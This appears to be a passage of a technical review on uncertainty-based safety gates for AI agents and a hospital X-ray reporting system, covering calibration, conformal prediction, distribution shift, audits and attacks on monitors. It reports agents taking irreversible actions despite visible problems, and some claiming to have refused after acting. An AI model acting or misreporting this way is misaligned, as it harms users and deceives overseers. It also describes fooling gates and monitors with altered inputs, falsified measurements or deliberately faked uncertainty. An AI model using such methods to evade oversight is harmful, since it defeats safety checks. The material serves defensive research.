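Lin and colleagues propose a checkpoint metric for scoring an agent's estimates of task success. At chosen steps of each run, they record the agent's stated probability that the task will succeed. They group similar probabilities, compare each group's average with the share of its runs that succeeded, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of checkpoints in the group. They also measure how well the estimates rank successful runs above failed ones, with a score of 0.5 equal to chance.

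They compared stated confidence with a baseline that saw only the step number:

| Task and model | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, step number | Ranking, stated | Ranking, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

The step number predicts failure in ALFWorld because successful runs finish early and failing ones continue towards the 50-step limit. On HotpotQA, stated confidence ranked the runs slightly better than the step number did, but the difference could be due to chance. With a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stated confidence was clearly better at ranking the HotpotQA runs, but its calibration error was 0.248. The calibration comparison is somewhat unfair to stated confidence, because the researchers fitted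 the baseline to outcomes but did not adjust the stated confidence. Recalibrating the stated confidence removed most of its calibration error but did not improve its ranking.

The average also obscures how calibration changes from step to step. On HotpotQA, Qwen's confidence was 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. A single correction for all steps cut the calibration error to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Confidence was too high late in the run in all four configurations tested. Late overconfidence is a serious problem for the hospital's agent, which files the report and cancels the scan near the end, so the hospital should check calibration separately at those steps.

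Other common estimates do little better. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh et al., 2026) distinguishes the uncertainty of a single turn from that of the whole run. It averages three measures over the runs of two models on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and uses the averages to predict failure. The ranking scores range from 0.47 to 0.69, and many are close to chance. An average also treats uncertainty as if it only accumulates, but an agent that starts unsure can resolve its uncertainty by asking the customer a question.

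### Passing uncertain steps to a larger model

A gate can still use uncertainty to decide who takes the next step. KnowNo asks a person. The system in Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, asks a larger language model instead:

1. A small, cheap model reasons about the situation and proposes an action.
2. The system computes the action's uncertainty from the probabilities the model gave to its words: −(1/L) Σ log pᵢ, where L is the number of word fragments, or tokens.
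3. If the result is above a threshold, the larger model reasons from scratch and chooses the action. The system carries out that choice without a further check.

The researchers set the threshold using 100 runs of the small model alone, choosing the value that would have led to about five calls to the larger model per run. The threshold therefore limits use of the larger model but provides no guarantee about errors.

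On 400 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen3-80B succeeded 68.3% of the time alone and 80.8% with help from GPT-5.2 on about 15% of steps. GPT-5.2 alone succeeded 78.3% of the time and cost $45.21, compared with $16.25 for the combination. But calling GPT-5.2 at random steps raised success to 77.0%, so most of the improvement came from the larger model's help, regardless of which steps it helped with. In MiniGrid, a simulated maze, the combination succeeded 95.0% of the time, random calls 93.0% and GPT-5.2 alone 99.0%.

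The calls in ALFWorld came mostly late in a run, after the small model had already made mistakes. Lin and colleagues found that the first mistake in ALFWorld typically came a fifth to a third of the way through, at steps where the models' stated confidence averaged about 85%. The agents returned to their earlier distance from the goal in about 60% of these runs, but at most 10% of the runs succeeded, because the mistake and recovery had used up too many steps. An uncertainty signal that rises only after a mistake has visible effects therefore comes too late to save many of these runs.

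Piatrashyn and colleagues point out that once the gate passes some steps to the larger model, the small model faces different situations, and its uncertainty scores no longer follow the distribution used to set the threshold. In their tests, this changed the number of calls only slightly. They suggest adjusting the threshold during a warm-up period with the larger model switched on.

The effect can be more harmful in a safety gate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs contain an early error and the gate catches 80 of them. The other 20 continue because their uncertainty was low. If a second check catches 80% of errors independently, only 4 remain, but if it relies on the same signal, it may miss all 20. The hospital should therefore measure how many errors the second check catches in runs that passed the first. It also has to repeat the measurement when it changes an earlier threshold, because that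 changes which runs reach the later steps.

### Stopping a run on accumulated evidence

Some failures show up only as a pattern over many steps, such as an agent that keeps repeating a command that doesn't work. A monitor that tests for this at every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. With a 1% false alarm rate per step and independent alarms, it would wrongly stop 39% of good runs within 50 steps.

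Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, control this risk over the whole run. Their method learns simple rules from past runs, for example "the agent repeated an action and the tool failed". In use, it works like a series of bets that the run is failing:

1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. At each step, check whether any rule applies. Let X be 1 if one does and 0 if none does.
3. Multiply the stake by exp(λX) / (1 − p₀ + p₀ exp(λ)), where p₀ is a reference rate for runs that need no intervention and λ sets the size of the bet.
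4. Intervene when the stake reaches 1/α.

If the rules apply no more often than p₀, the stake does not grow on average, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If the rate exceeds p₀ in a share ε of good runs, this bound becomes α + ε. The method learns the rules and p₀ from data, which adds further error terms to the full guarantee. The guarantee requires past and future runs of the same type to be exchangeable, and the learned monitor's behaviour to stay stable when one training run changes.

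The researchers tested the method with a small coding agent on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. They used 180 runs for learning and 120 for evaluation, with α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1. Each step where a rule applied multiplied the stake by about 1.07, and each step where none applied multiplied it by about 0.77, so the stake took 73 matching steps in a row to reach 100.

The monitor stopped 29 of the 98 failing runs and 3 of the 22 successful ones, which cut the text the models processed by 34%. The success rate rose from 18.3% across all runs to 21.6% among those allowed to continue, but the number of solved bugs fell from 22 to 19. With only 22 successful runs, the true rate at which the monitor stops successful runs could be anywhere from about 3% to 35%.

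This method limits how often the system stops a good run, which is the less dangerous error for a safety gate. Of the 98 failing runs, 69 continued to the end, and the method could not intervene before step 50. The hospital could use such a monitor to catch an agent that is stuck in a loop, but it would still need a check before each action that can harm a patient.

### Committing only when every interpretation allows it

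Akewar and Ranjan (2026), in *SafeCommit*, describe a check of this kind for agents that rely on stored notes, which may be old, contradictory or planted by an attacker. Suppose the hospital's agent wants to cancel a CT scan because a note says that the patient no longer needs it. The note may be current, it may predate a new reason for the scan, or it may belong to another patient with the same name. Only in the first case is it safe to cancel. The gate would proceed as follows:

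1. List the possible interpretations of the evidence.
2. Score how badly each one fits the evidence, and use a conformal cut-off to keep a set that contains the true interpretation with probability at least 1 − α.
3. Commit to the action only if it is safe under every interpretation in the set.
4. Otherwise, choose a probe with little or no side effect, such as looking up the date of the scan request. The best probe is the one expected to remove the most obstacles to a safe action for its cost. Then repeat the check.
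5. If no probe is worthwhile or the limit on probes is reached, defer, escalate or abstain.

This applies the all-members rule to interpretations instead of diagnoses, so the probability of an unsafe commitment is again at most α. If step 1 has probability β of omitting the true interpretation, the limit rises to α + β.

The researchers tested the method in a simulator with three to six interpretations per case, at α = 0.05:

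| Gate | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the best-fitting interpretation | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Make one random probe, then act | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0% |
| SafeCommit without probes | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% |
| SafeCommit with up to two probes | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% |

Without probes, the gate committed in 47.2% of cases. Unsafe commitments made up 2.5% of all cases, so 5.3% of commitments (2.5/47.2) were unsafe, slightly more than α. With probes, the gate committed in every case, and the share of commitments that were unsafe fell to 2.6%.

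These probes always returned the right answer, but real records may not. The results also depend on a complete list of interpretations. When the simulator omitted the true interpretation in 10.1% of cases, unsafe actions rose to 10.1% and the gate still withheld no actions, because nothing indicated that an interpretation was missing.

As with the debating language models, ordinary calibration does not guarantee coverage if the system determines when to stop, so the hospital should calibrate on cases that went through the same probing. The guarantee covers only one commitment, so Akewar and Ranjan suggest either dividing a total risk budget among the commitments in a task or certifying again after every action that changes the state.

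### Do agents stop by themselves?

In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether capable agents notice such problems without a separate gate, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, which makes it wrong to proceed with one of them. A model gets credit for a pair only if it acts on the task where proceeding is right and explicitly refuses or asks for clarification on the other, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

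In some pairs, the agent can see the problem at the start, because the instruction is contradictory or a necessary tool is missing. In others it emerges during execution, for example when two records disagree. The table gives the share of pairs that selected models got right, averaged over the categories of each kind:

| Model | Visible at the start | Found during execution | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|
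| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.2% | 53.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60.4% | 57.7% | 59.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.0% | 52.4% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.6% | 55.6% | 52.5% |
| GLM-5 | 50.2% | 43.9% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35.6% | 39.0% | 36.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.8% | 27.8% | 33.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.3% | 40.7% | 33.0% |

The 17 models averaged 45.4% on problems visible at the start and 46.2% on those found during execution. The type of problem mattered more than its timing. Models got 67% of pairs right when a tool was missing but only 28% when evidence conflicted. Developers have since released newer models, so the ranking is less informative than the way the models failed.

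In 74% of the failures on problems that emerged during execution, a tool's output had already shown the problem and the agent went ahead anyway. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs that called for restraint, the agent took the action and then told the user that it had refused. The models were no more careful when an action would change something. They abstained correctly on 58.5% of such tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. The hospital should therefore keep its own list of irreversible actions and check the system's logs, rather than the agent's account, to see whether one has taken place.

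Another option is to ask the model at a checkpoint whether its next action is safe. *SameFact* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) compares such answers with what the same models do when free to act. It uses 300 pairs of situations, and the two situations in each pair differ in one fact, such as whether a policy permits or forbids an upload. The paper measures how much that fact changes the model's response in three formats: a verdict of "allow" or "block", a choice between taking the action and stopping, and a free choice of the next action. A score of 100 would mean that the model always accepts the action in the safe version and never in the unsafe one.

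| Model | Verdict | Act or stop | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.2 | 68.0 | 42.0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 70.6 | 46.0 | 40.1 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 58.8 | 36.1 | 1.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 54.8 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 53.9 | 45.0 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.8 | 40.9 | 10.8 |

GLM gave a verdict of "block" for 59.4% of the unsafe actions, but it chose 98.3% of them when free to act. A further experiment showed that part of this gap comes from the wording. Presenting the decision as a checkpoint raised the effect of the safety fact by 8 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model. The tests recorded only the first response, so the models might have corrected themselves later, but a later correction would not help after an irreversible action.

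An explicit checkpoint is therefore better than leaving the choice to the agent, and good answers to safety questions are weak evidence of safe behaviour. But the checkpoint question is not enough on its own, since GLM's verdicts allowed about 40% of the unsafe actions.

### Spending the budget where errors are permanent

An error in a draft matters only if it survives until the agent acts on it, so the hospital need not divide its error budget equally. Suppose 17 of the agent's 20 steps are reversible, such as fetching films and drafting text, and later checks correct 90% of the errors in them. The other three file the report, send the letter and cancel the scan. The hospital could then set these limits:

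| Steps | Error rate per step | Share left uncorrected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 reversible | 2% | 10% | 3.4% |
| 3 irreversible | 0.5% | 100% | 1.5% |

The total is 4.9%, within the 5% budget. The reversible steps now have eight times the allowance they had under an equal split, so the gate can admit many more of them. The irreversible steps have twice their earlier allowance. But if later checks correct only 80% of the errors, the reversible steps alone use 6.8%, so the hospital has to measure the correction rate before relying on it.

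This budget counts all permanent errors equally. If wrongly cancelling a scan does more harm than sending a badly worded letter, the cancellation should get a smaller share of the 1.5%. An agent that changes an appointment should also secure the new one before it cancels the old one, as the stranded passengers in the flight example show. The hospital can make some steps reversible for a while, for instance by holding each letter for an hour before sending it, so that later checks have time to find an error. This works only if nobody acts on the letter in the meantime and the delay does not harm the patient.

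## Distribution shift, missing outcomes and attacks on the estimate

An error budget depends on error rates that the hospital measured before it started using the gate. Those rates can become wrong if the films change, if nobody learns the true answers, if the list of labels omits a danger, or if someone tampers with the images or the model.

### When the cases change

The hospital group's cut-off of 0.83 gives 90% coverage on films like its calibration films. Suppose the model gives the true label a lower probability on films from the new X-ray machine, so that only 75% of them score 0.83 or less. A quarter of their prediction sets then omit the true label. If the machine takes 200 of the day's 1,000 films, coverage across all films falls only from 90% to 87%, so the hospital has to measure coverage separately for each machine to see the problem.

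In *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis*, Chutani and Yalavarthy (2026) tested classifiers of retinal scans at an eye hospital in Tehran that had supplied no training data. One model's coverage there was 75.4%, although the hospital used the same make of scanner as the training sites. On scans from several manufacturers, coverage stayed near 92%, so a new site can reduce coverage more than a new make of scanner.

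The guarantee also breaks when label frequencies change, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) demonstrates on tissue images. Suppose the hospital's sets contain the true label for 94% of normal films, 84% of films with minor findings and 64% of urgent ones. If these groups make up 70%, 25% and 5% of films, coverage is 90%. In an emergency department where the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%, coverage is 82%, even with the same machine and model.

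Average coverage can hide such losses. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (Akhtar and Tanveer, 2026) reports a skin-image classifier with 96.4% coverage overall but only 77.0% for actinic keratosis, a precancerous condition. The worst-covered disease varied with the model and the dataset, and could not be reliably predicted from how often each disease appeared in the training data. The paper's method finds diseases with poor coverage in validation data and gives each its own cut-off, which raised coverage for actinic keratosis to 97.0%. The formal guarantee applies only if later images of the disease resemble the calibration images.

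An average coverage of 90% can also combine 80% at one hospital with 100% at another. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested separate cut-offs for patients with and without a particular measurement on record, using predictions of death in intensive care at 82 hospitals. The separate cut-offs improved coverage for the worse-covered group when the hospitals were pooled. When each hospital was evaluated separately, the gain was smaller for two of the three models, and coverage for that group got worse for the third.

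### Warning signs without labels

True labels often arrive late, so the hospital also needs warning signs that don't depend on them. *The dashboard says “perfect”* examines programs that detect network intrusions. When the researchers applied a standard model to traffic from a different year, coverage fell to between 14.5% and 38%, against a target of 90%. The share of cases whose prediction set didn't have exactly one member rose to between 42% and 85%, up to nine times its usual level, and this rise was visible without labels.

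The effect on a gate depended on the direction of the shift. When the model was trained on 2017 traffic and tested on 2018 traffic, 97.9% of its single-member sets were correct, because nearly all the misses were in cases that a gate would hold back. With the years reversed, only 42.3% were correct.

Prediction sets do not always grow when coverage falls, so this warning sign can fail. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) reports on five models trained to recognise kidney disease with data from a hospital in India and tested on 97 patients in Boston. The sets contained the correct answer for only 21% to 25% of patients, against a target of 90%, yet four of the five models gave single-member sets to at least 80% of patients. A gate that accepted single-member sets would have admitted mostly wrong answers. The test was unusually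 harsh, because seven of the 24 inputs were missing in Boston and Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian data.

The hospital should also watch the admission rate. Nazarov, Gharib and colleagues (2026) chose a cut-off that admitted 90% of patients, but it admitted 92.5% to 95.9% on scanners they had left out of the calibration (*Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?*). The cause is unclear because both the patients and the hardware differed between scanners, but a rise like this removes human readings without anyone having decided to do so.

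Shift can also make a gate too cautious. *Green SARC* (2026) is about controlling the costs of software agents. In it, a cut-off set on short conversations had 98.8% coverage on long ones instead of the intended 90%, so the system rejected work unnecessarily.

### Recalibrating and reweighting

The most direct repair is to label films from the new machine or site and compute a new cut-off from them, but this may greatly reduce automation. In Chutani and Yalavarthy's test, local recalibration raised coverage from 75.4% to 95.4% but reduced the share of single-member sets from 94.8% to 20.7%.

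New labels can also show where the old model fails. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses part of a small local sample to train a second model, which predicts whether the old model is right. Suppose the only labels are "normal" and "abnormal", the old model calls a film normal, and the second model gives this a 70% chance of being correct. The method then replaces the old probabilities with 0.70 for normal and 0.30 for abnormal. It computes the cut-off from the rest of the sample, which guarantees average coverage. In tests, the method also improved coverage on difficult cases.

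If the hospital has no labels from the new setting, it can sometimes reweight the old ones. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration case with input x the weight

w(x) = frequency of x among new cases / frequency of x among calibration cases.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 calibration films come from patients under 60, but half the patients at a new clinic are older. Films of younger patients get a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and films of older patients get 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The cut-off is the lowest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − alpha of the total weight. The total includes the new film's own weight, which the method places above all the calibration scores.

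Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on measurements of aircraft-wing noise with an artificial shift. Ordinary coverage fell from 90.2% to 82.2%, and the correct weights restored it to 90.8%. The results varied more from trial to trial, because weighting relies heavily on a few cases. A common estimate of the effective sample size is

(Σw)² / Σw²,

which gives 640 for the 1,000 films in the example.

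The method assumes that the relation between image and label stays the same, and that every kind of new case also occurs among the calibration cases. It therefore suits a new mix of patients, but not a machine that produces images with a contrast absent from the calibration films, because calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe similar weights for changes in how common each label is. Those weights assume that films with a given label still look the same. Real shifts may satisfy neither assumption. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a study of pancreatic cancer, weighted and unweighted sets both had 84.7% coverage in a new group of patients, below the 95% target.

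### Adjusting alpha after every result

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how the data change. Their method keeps a working alpha, αₜ, and updates it after each case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target, γ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 if it contained it. With a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.01, a miss lowers the working alpha by 0.009 and a hit raises it by 0.001. The working alpha therefore stays level when the sets miss one label in ten. A larger step size adapts faster but makes the sets fluctuate more.

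Over T cases, the share of misses differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

If the working alpha starts at 0.1, this is 91/T, or about 0.9 percentage points after 10,000 films. Most of that allowance is for too few misses. The same proof shows that the number of misses can exceed a tenth of the films by at most 11.

The guarantee is a long-run average, so runs of errors remain possible. After 400 hits in a row, the working alpha has risen from 0.1 to 0.5. There can then be as many as 56 misses in a row before it drops below zero and every set contains every label. The clinical safety officer should therefore put a ceiling on the working alpha. With a ceiling of 0.1, a run can't exceed 12 misses, and the limit on excess misses still holds, but the sets will sometimes be larger than necessary.

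Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock-market volatility. A fixed cut-off failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method kept coverage close to 90%. In *Green SARC*, adaptive updating brought coverage down from 98.8% to 90.0%. However, *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) found in simulations that standard online methods performed poorly just after a sudden change, and proposed a version that recovers faster. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès later developed a method with limits on errors over shorter periods. It does not require the size of the shift in advance, but its limits can be turned into a statement about coverage only if coverage varies smoothly with alpha.

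All these updates need the true answer soon after each decision. A stock's volatility is known the next day, but the true answer for an X-ray report that no radiologist reads may never be known.

### When the gate hides its own errors

Suppose the gate files 600 of the day's reports and sends the other 400 films to radiologists. The hospital learns the true labels of the 400, but it learns about an error among the 600 only if a patient comes back or a doctor complains. If the software counts a missing label as a hit, the 600 filed reports raise the working alpha by 0.6 in one day, however many of them are wrong. Recalibrating on the 400 films alone doesn't solve the problem, because those are the films the model was uncertain about, and they provide no evidence about its confident mistakes.

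Biopsies had established the diagnosis of every patient in the ultrasound data of Nazarov and colleagues, so the researchers could check the cases their rule admitted as well as those it deferred. The rule deferred 76 patients, 44 of whom had cancer. It admitted 221 patients with cancer, 46 of whom the model had classified as benign. A clinic that learned only the outcomes of deferred cases would not know about these 46 missed cancers.

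The remedy is to audit admitted cases at random. Before filing a report, the system could, with a probability of 5%, send the film to a radiologist who doesn't know that the gate admitted it. This yields about 30 readings a day. If the readings are correct, the share that contradict the system's report is an unbiased estimate of the error rate among admitted cases. Staff should not choose the films themselves, since they would probably pick suspicious ones and overestimate the error rate.

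To recalibrate, the hospital can combine the 30 audited films with the 400 that radiologists read anyway. Each audited film represents 20 admitted ones, so it gets a weight of 20, and each of the others gets a weight of 1. The 430 labelled films then have an effective sample size of 1,000²/(400 × 1² + 30 × 20²), or about 81.

Audits at this rate are also slow. Collecting the 2,995 error-free cases needed to show an error rate of at most 0.1% takes 100 days. Suppose 60 of the 600 reports filed each day come from the new machine and 5% of those are wrong. The audit covers three of the machine's films a day and needs 20 on average to find an error, so almost a week passes and the system files about 20 wrong reports before the audit finds one. If the hospital audited half of the machine's admitted films, it would have a 79% chance of finding an error on the first day. Audit rates may differ between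 groups as long as the hospital records each rate and none is zero.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Careful Judge*, describe a gate called CARE that builds random reviews into its normal operation. It works on yes-or-no decisions:

1. A statistical model learns where the AI and the human reviewers disagree, and corrects the AI's prediction and confidence on similar cases.
2. The gate admits a case if the corrected confidence exceeds a threshold and a random draw has not selected the case for review.
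3. A person decides every other case.
4. The system adjusts the threshold using past reviews, weighted to correct for how it selected them.

In its simplest form, the weight in step 4 is 1 divided by the probability of selection, as in the audit example. CARE guarantees that at any time, the probability of a wrong final decision is at most a chosen limit. In tests on driving, hate speech, robot safety and workplace hazards, it needed 25% to 81% fewer human reviews than the methods it was compared with. With a 5% limit on the workplace videos, it sent 21.7% of cases to people, while a calibrated threshold without learning sent 57.1%.

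The 5% limit applies to all cases, so the error rate among the 78.3% that the gate admitted could be as high as 6.4%. The proof assumes that human decisions are always correct and that new cases come from the same distribution. CARE can handle the changes that its own learning and selection cause, but its guarantee does not cover a new scanner.

A system that uses the labels in its calibration data to choose new cases needs weights that account for that choice. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) calls this situation feedback covariate shift. The ordinary weighted method does not cover it, because that method assumes that the new distribution does not depend on the calibration data.

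### Dangers that are not on the list

A conformal set can contain only the labels on the model's list. Suppose the hospital's next model recognises specific conditions, such as pneumonia and a collapsed lung, and "normal" means that it found none of them. A feeding tube that has slipped into the lung is not on the list. If 10 of the day's 1,000 films show unlisted problems and all 10 get the set {normal}, they lower coverage by at most one percentage point. But if the gate files 600 reports, including those 10, they alone make 1.7% of the filed reports wrong.

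Calibration won't reveal a missing outcome if the calibration labels come from the same list. KnowNo added an option for anything not listed, but an "other" label helps only with the kinds of unlisted outcomes that appear in the calibration cases. Akhtar and Tanveer instead defer a case when its prediction set is empty or its image differs too much from reference images. These checks can catch a strange image, but they may miss a misplaced tube if it is a small detail in an otherwise ordinary film.

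The hospital therefore also needs checks that don't depend on the model. Grosvenor and colleagues point to the nuclear industry, where a software fault can affect every copy of a program at once and the established defence is to use systems of different design. The hospital could set a hard condition that any patient whose treatment record shows a newly placed tube goes to a radiologist. Such rules cover only dangers that someone has thought of, so after each incident that reveals a new one, the hospital should add a rule and search its filed reports for similar cases.

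### Deliberately altered images

An attacker can alter an input so that a wrong answer looks certain, which gets a bad action past the gate. An attacker can also make right answers look doubtful, which sends cases to the fallback and can overload the reviewers. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) discusses earlier research on both kinds of attack, including attacks that corrupt the training data instead of the input.

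Ordinary conformal guarantees don't cover altered images, because these are not exchangeable with the calibration films. Robust conformal prediction adds a safety margin to the cut-off. If an attacker can change a label's score by at most δ, the set should include every label whose score is at most 0.83 + δ. Whenever the original image's true label would have been in the ordinary set, it is then in the larger set too, so coverage is still at least 90%. The cost is larger sets:

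| Normal, minor, urgent | Ordinary set | δ = 0.10 | δ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | {normal} | {normal} | {normal, minor} |
| 0.74, 0.20, 0.06 | {normal, minor} | {normal, minor} | All three |
| 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | {normal} | All three | All three |
| 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | All three | All three | All three |

Under the single-member rule, the gate could file reports for two of these films with no margin, one with a margin of 0.10, and none with a margin of 0.15. The developers also have to prove that δ is large enough. One way is to average the model's output over many copies of the image with random noise added, because a small alteration can change that average only slightly. The guarantee does not cover larger alterations, such as replacing the whole image with another patient's.

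### When the monitor's measurements are false

Independent sources make an attack harder, because the attacker has to falsify several of them consistently. If at most one of three thermometers gives a false reading, the two that agree are right, but if there are only two thermometers and they disagree, nobody can tell which one is wrong.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) generalises this to run-time monitors, which hand control to a verified backup when a system approaches danger. The paper applies the result to mobile networks, where many measurements come from phones that an attacker may own. Suppose the attacker can falsify any q measurement channels. Without measurement noise, the monitor can keep the system safe and intervene only when necessary if and only if, after removing any 2q channels, the rest still determine whether the system is safe. Al-Eryani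 calls this condition 2q-sparse observability.

The number is 2q because the same data can have two explanations, each with a different set of q channels compromised. If the remaining channels can't separate a safe state from an unsafe one, the attacker can produce identical measurements for both. No monitor that uses only those measurements can then distinguish the two states.

The monitor can tolerate more false channels when it doesn't have to determine the system's full state. On a model network, it could tolerate one false channel when determining the full state, two when detecting an outage in any cell, and three when checking only the total load. Having three trusted counters inside the base station, which the attacker couldn't influence, helped more. The monitor could then tolerate six false channels instead of two when detecting an outage, because the trusted counters were sufficient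 on their own.

If too many channels may be false, the monitor can consider every state that fits the measurements and intervene if any of them is unsafe. It will not miss an unsafe state, but an attacker who pushes the system close to its limit can trigger the backup at will. Digital signatures don't prevent this, since a phone can accurately report a heavy load that its owner created on purpose. The calculated number of tolerable false channels is also sensitive to small modelling errors. In one test, an error of less than 1% in the network model changed that number by a factor of three.

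Al-Eryani also proves that a monitor that reads only software agents' messages cannot tolerate any corrupted channels. The agent must therefore be unable to alter the records and logs that the hospital's gate relies on.

### Uncertainty as a pretext

The owner of a model can also manipulate its uncertainty estimates. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. The lender trains its model to be uncertain about them and sends them through a long manual review, because refusing them might attract a regulator's attention.

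Their demonstration, called Mirage, trains the model normally except on the targeted group. For that group, it pushes the label probabilities close to equal but keeps the correct label slightly ahead. With three labels and a lead of 0.15, the correct label gets 0.43 and the others 0.28 each. The model still chooses the right answer, so an accuracy test does not reveal the manipulation. On loan data, the researchers targeted applicants under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a home-improvement loan. Overall accuracy was 91.7% before the change and 91.8% after.

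Calibration does reveal it, because the model is right far more often than its stated confidence implies. The lender may not want to show its model to an auditor, so the researchers designed a check that uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The lender commits to one version of the model, which it can't change later without detection. It then proves that this version produced the predictions on the auditor's reference cases, and that the gap between confidence and accuracy is below an agreed limit in every confidence band. The same kind of proof can show that the confidence score in a real decision came from that version.

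The check takes more time and communication for larger models. The loan model needed 0.42 seconds and 2.8 megabytes of communication per reference case. For a network that estimates age from photographs, the researchers put the figures at 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes, so checking 1,000 images would take almost four days.

Models can become poorly calibrated by accident, so a failed check does not prove bad intent. A passed check is weak evidence against it if the reference cases include few people from the targeted group. The researchers found that detection became less reliable as they removed such cases. An auditor could use the hospital group's published admission rates to identify patient groups whose films the gate rarely admits, then include many reference films from those groups.

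## Testing the gate before and after it is put into use

A calibration check like the one for the lender tests only the estimator. The hospital group also has to test the whole gate, because a sound estimate can still lead to wrong reports if a rule reads the wrong field or the threshold is too lenient. It can do this in five stages:

1. Write down the hazards and the highest acceptable error rate for each, such as 0.1% for wrong reports of any kind and 0.01% for missed urgent findings.
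2. Replay past films that nobody used to train the model or set a threshold.
3. Repeat the replay with planned shifts and faults.
4. Run the gate in shadow mode, in which it decides on every new film but files nothing.
5. Let it file reports, only a few at first.

The limits come first because staff who choose them after seeing the results can always find one that the gate meets.

In the replay, the gate should receive each patient's record as it stood when the film arrived. If it receives the finished record instead, a note written an hour later could make it hold back a film it would have admitted on the day. The training and test data also must not share films from the same patient. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, took a similar precaution with a system that detects runways for landing aircraft, because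 images of the same runway are nearly alike. They also found that only 64% of the available training images met the system's stated operating conditions.

To test the planned shifts, the hospital can leave one machine's films out of the calibration, change a film's contrast, delete a patient's age, crash the estimator, or edit a request between the check and the filing. Staff should write down the correct response to each fault before running the test.

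Shadow mode can reveal unplanned distribution shifts. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography AI in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). After a study of 115,973 past mammograms, the system ran at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases without affecting care. The researchers found a distribution shift and had to recalibrate the threshold.

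Shadow mode is also the last stage at which radiologists read every film, so it is the hospital's last chance to check all of the gate's decisions for errors. The radiologists should read the films without seeing the gate's decision. Even then, they can miss cancers, so their readings won't reveal every error. In the NHS study of past mammograms, which had 39 months of follow-up, the first radiologist had caught 43.7% of the cancers and the AI caught 54.1%.

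The last stage can be done in steps. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading*, Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) describe introducing a mammography AI at one centre, then at several, and then into full use. Their AI was an additional reader that could only add cases for review. A gate that removes human readings is riskier from its first day, so it needs smaller steps.

### Counting what the gate stops and admits

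Suppose the replay contains 10,000 films for which the system proposes a "normal" report, and 500 of those reports would be wrong. The gate stops 2,000 films, 400 with wrong reports and 1,600 with correct ones that didn't need to be stopped. The 8,000 films it admits contain 100 errors (1.25%), compared with about 400 (5%) if it had admitted 8,000 at random. If radiologists err on 2% of the stopped films, they add 40 errors, for a total of 140.

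The hospital should run simpler gates on the same films. The counts for hard conditions alone and uncertainty alone are invented:

| Gate | Admitted | Errors among admitted | Needless stops | Reviewers' errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Random, same admission rate | 8,000 | 400 (5%) | 1,900 | 40 | 440 |
| Hard conditions alone | 9,500 | 380 (4%) | 380 | 10 | 390 |
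| Uncertainty alone | 8,400 | 200 (2.4%) | 1,300 | 32 | 232 |
| Full gate | 8,000 | 100 (1.25%) | 1,600 | 40 | 140 |
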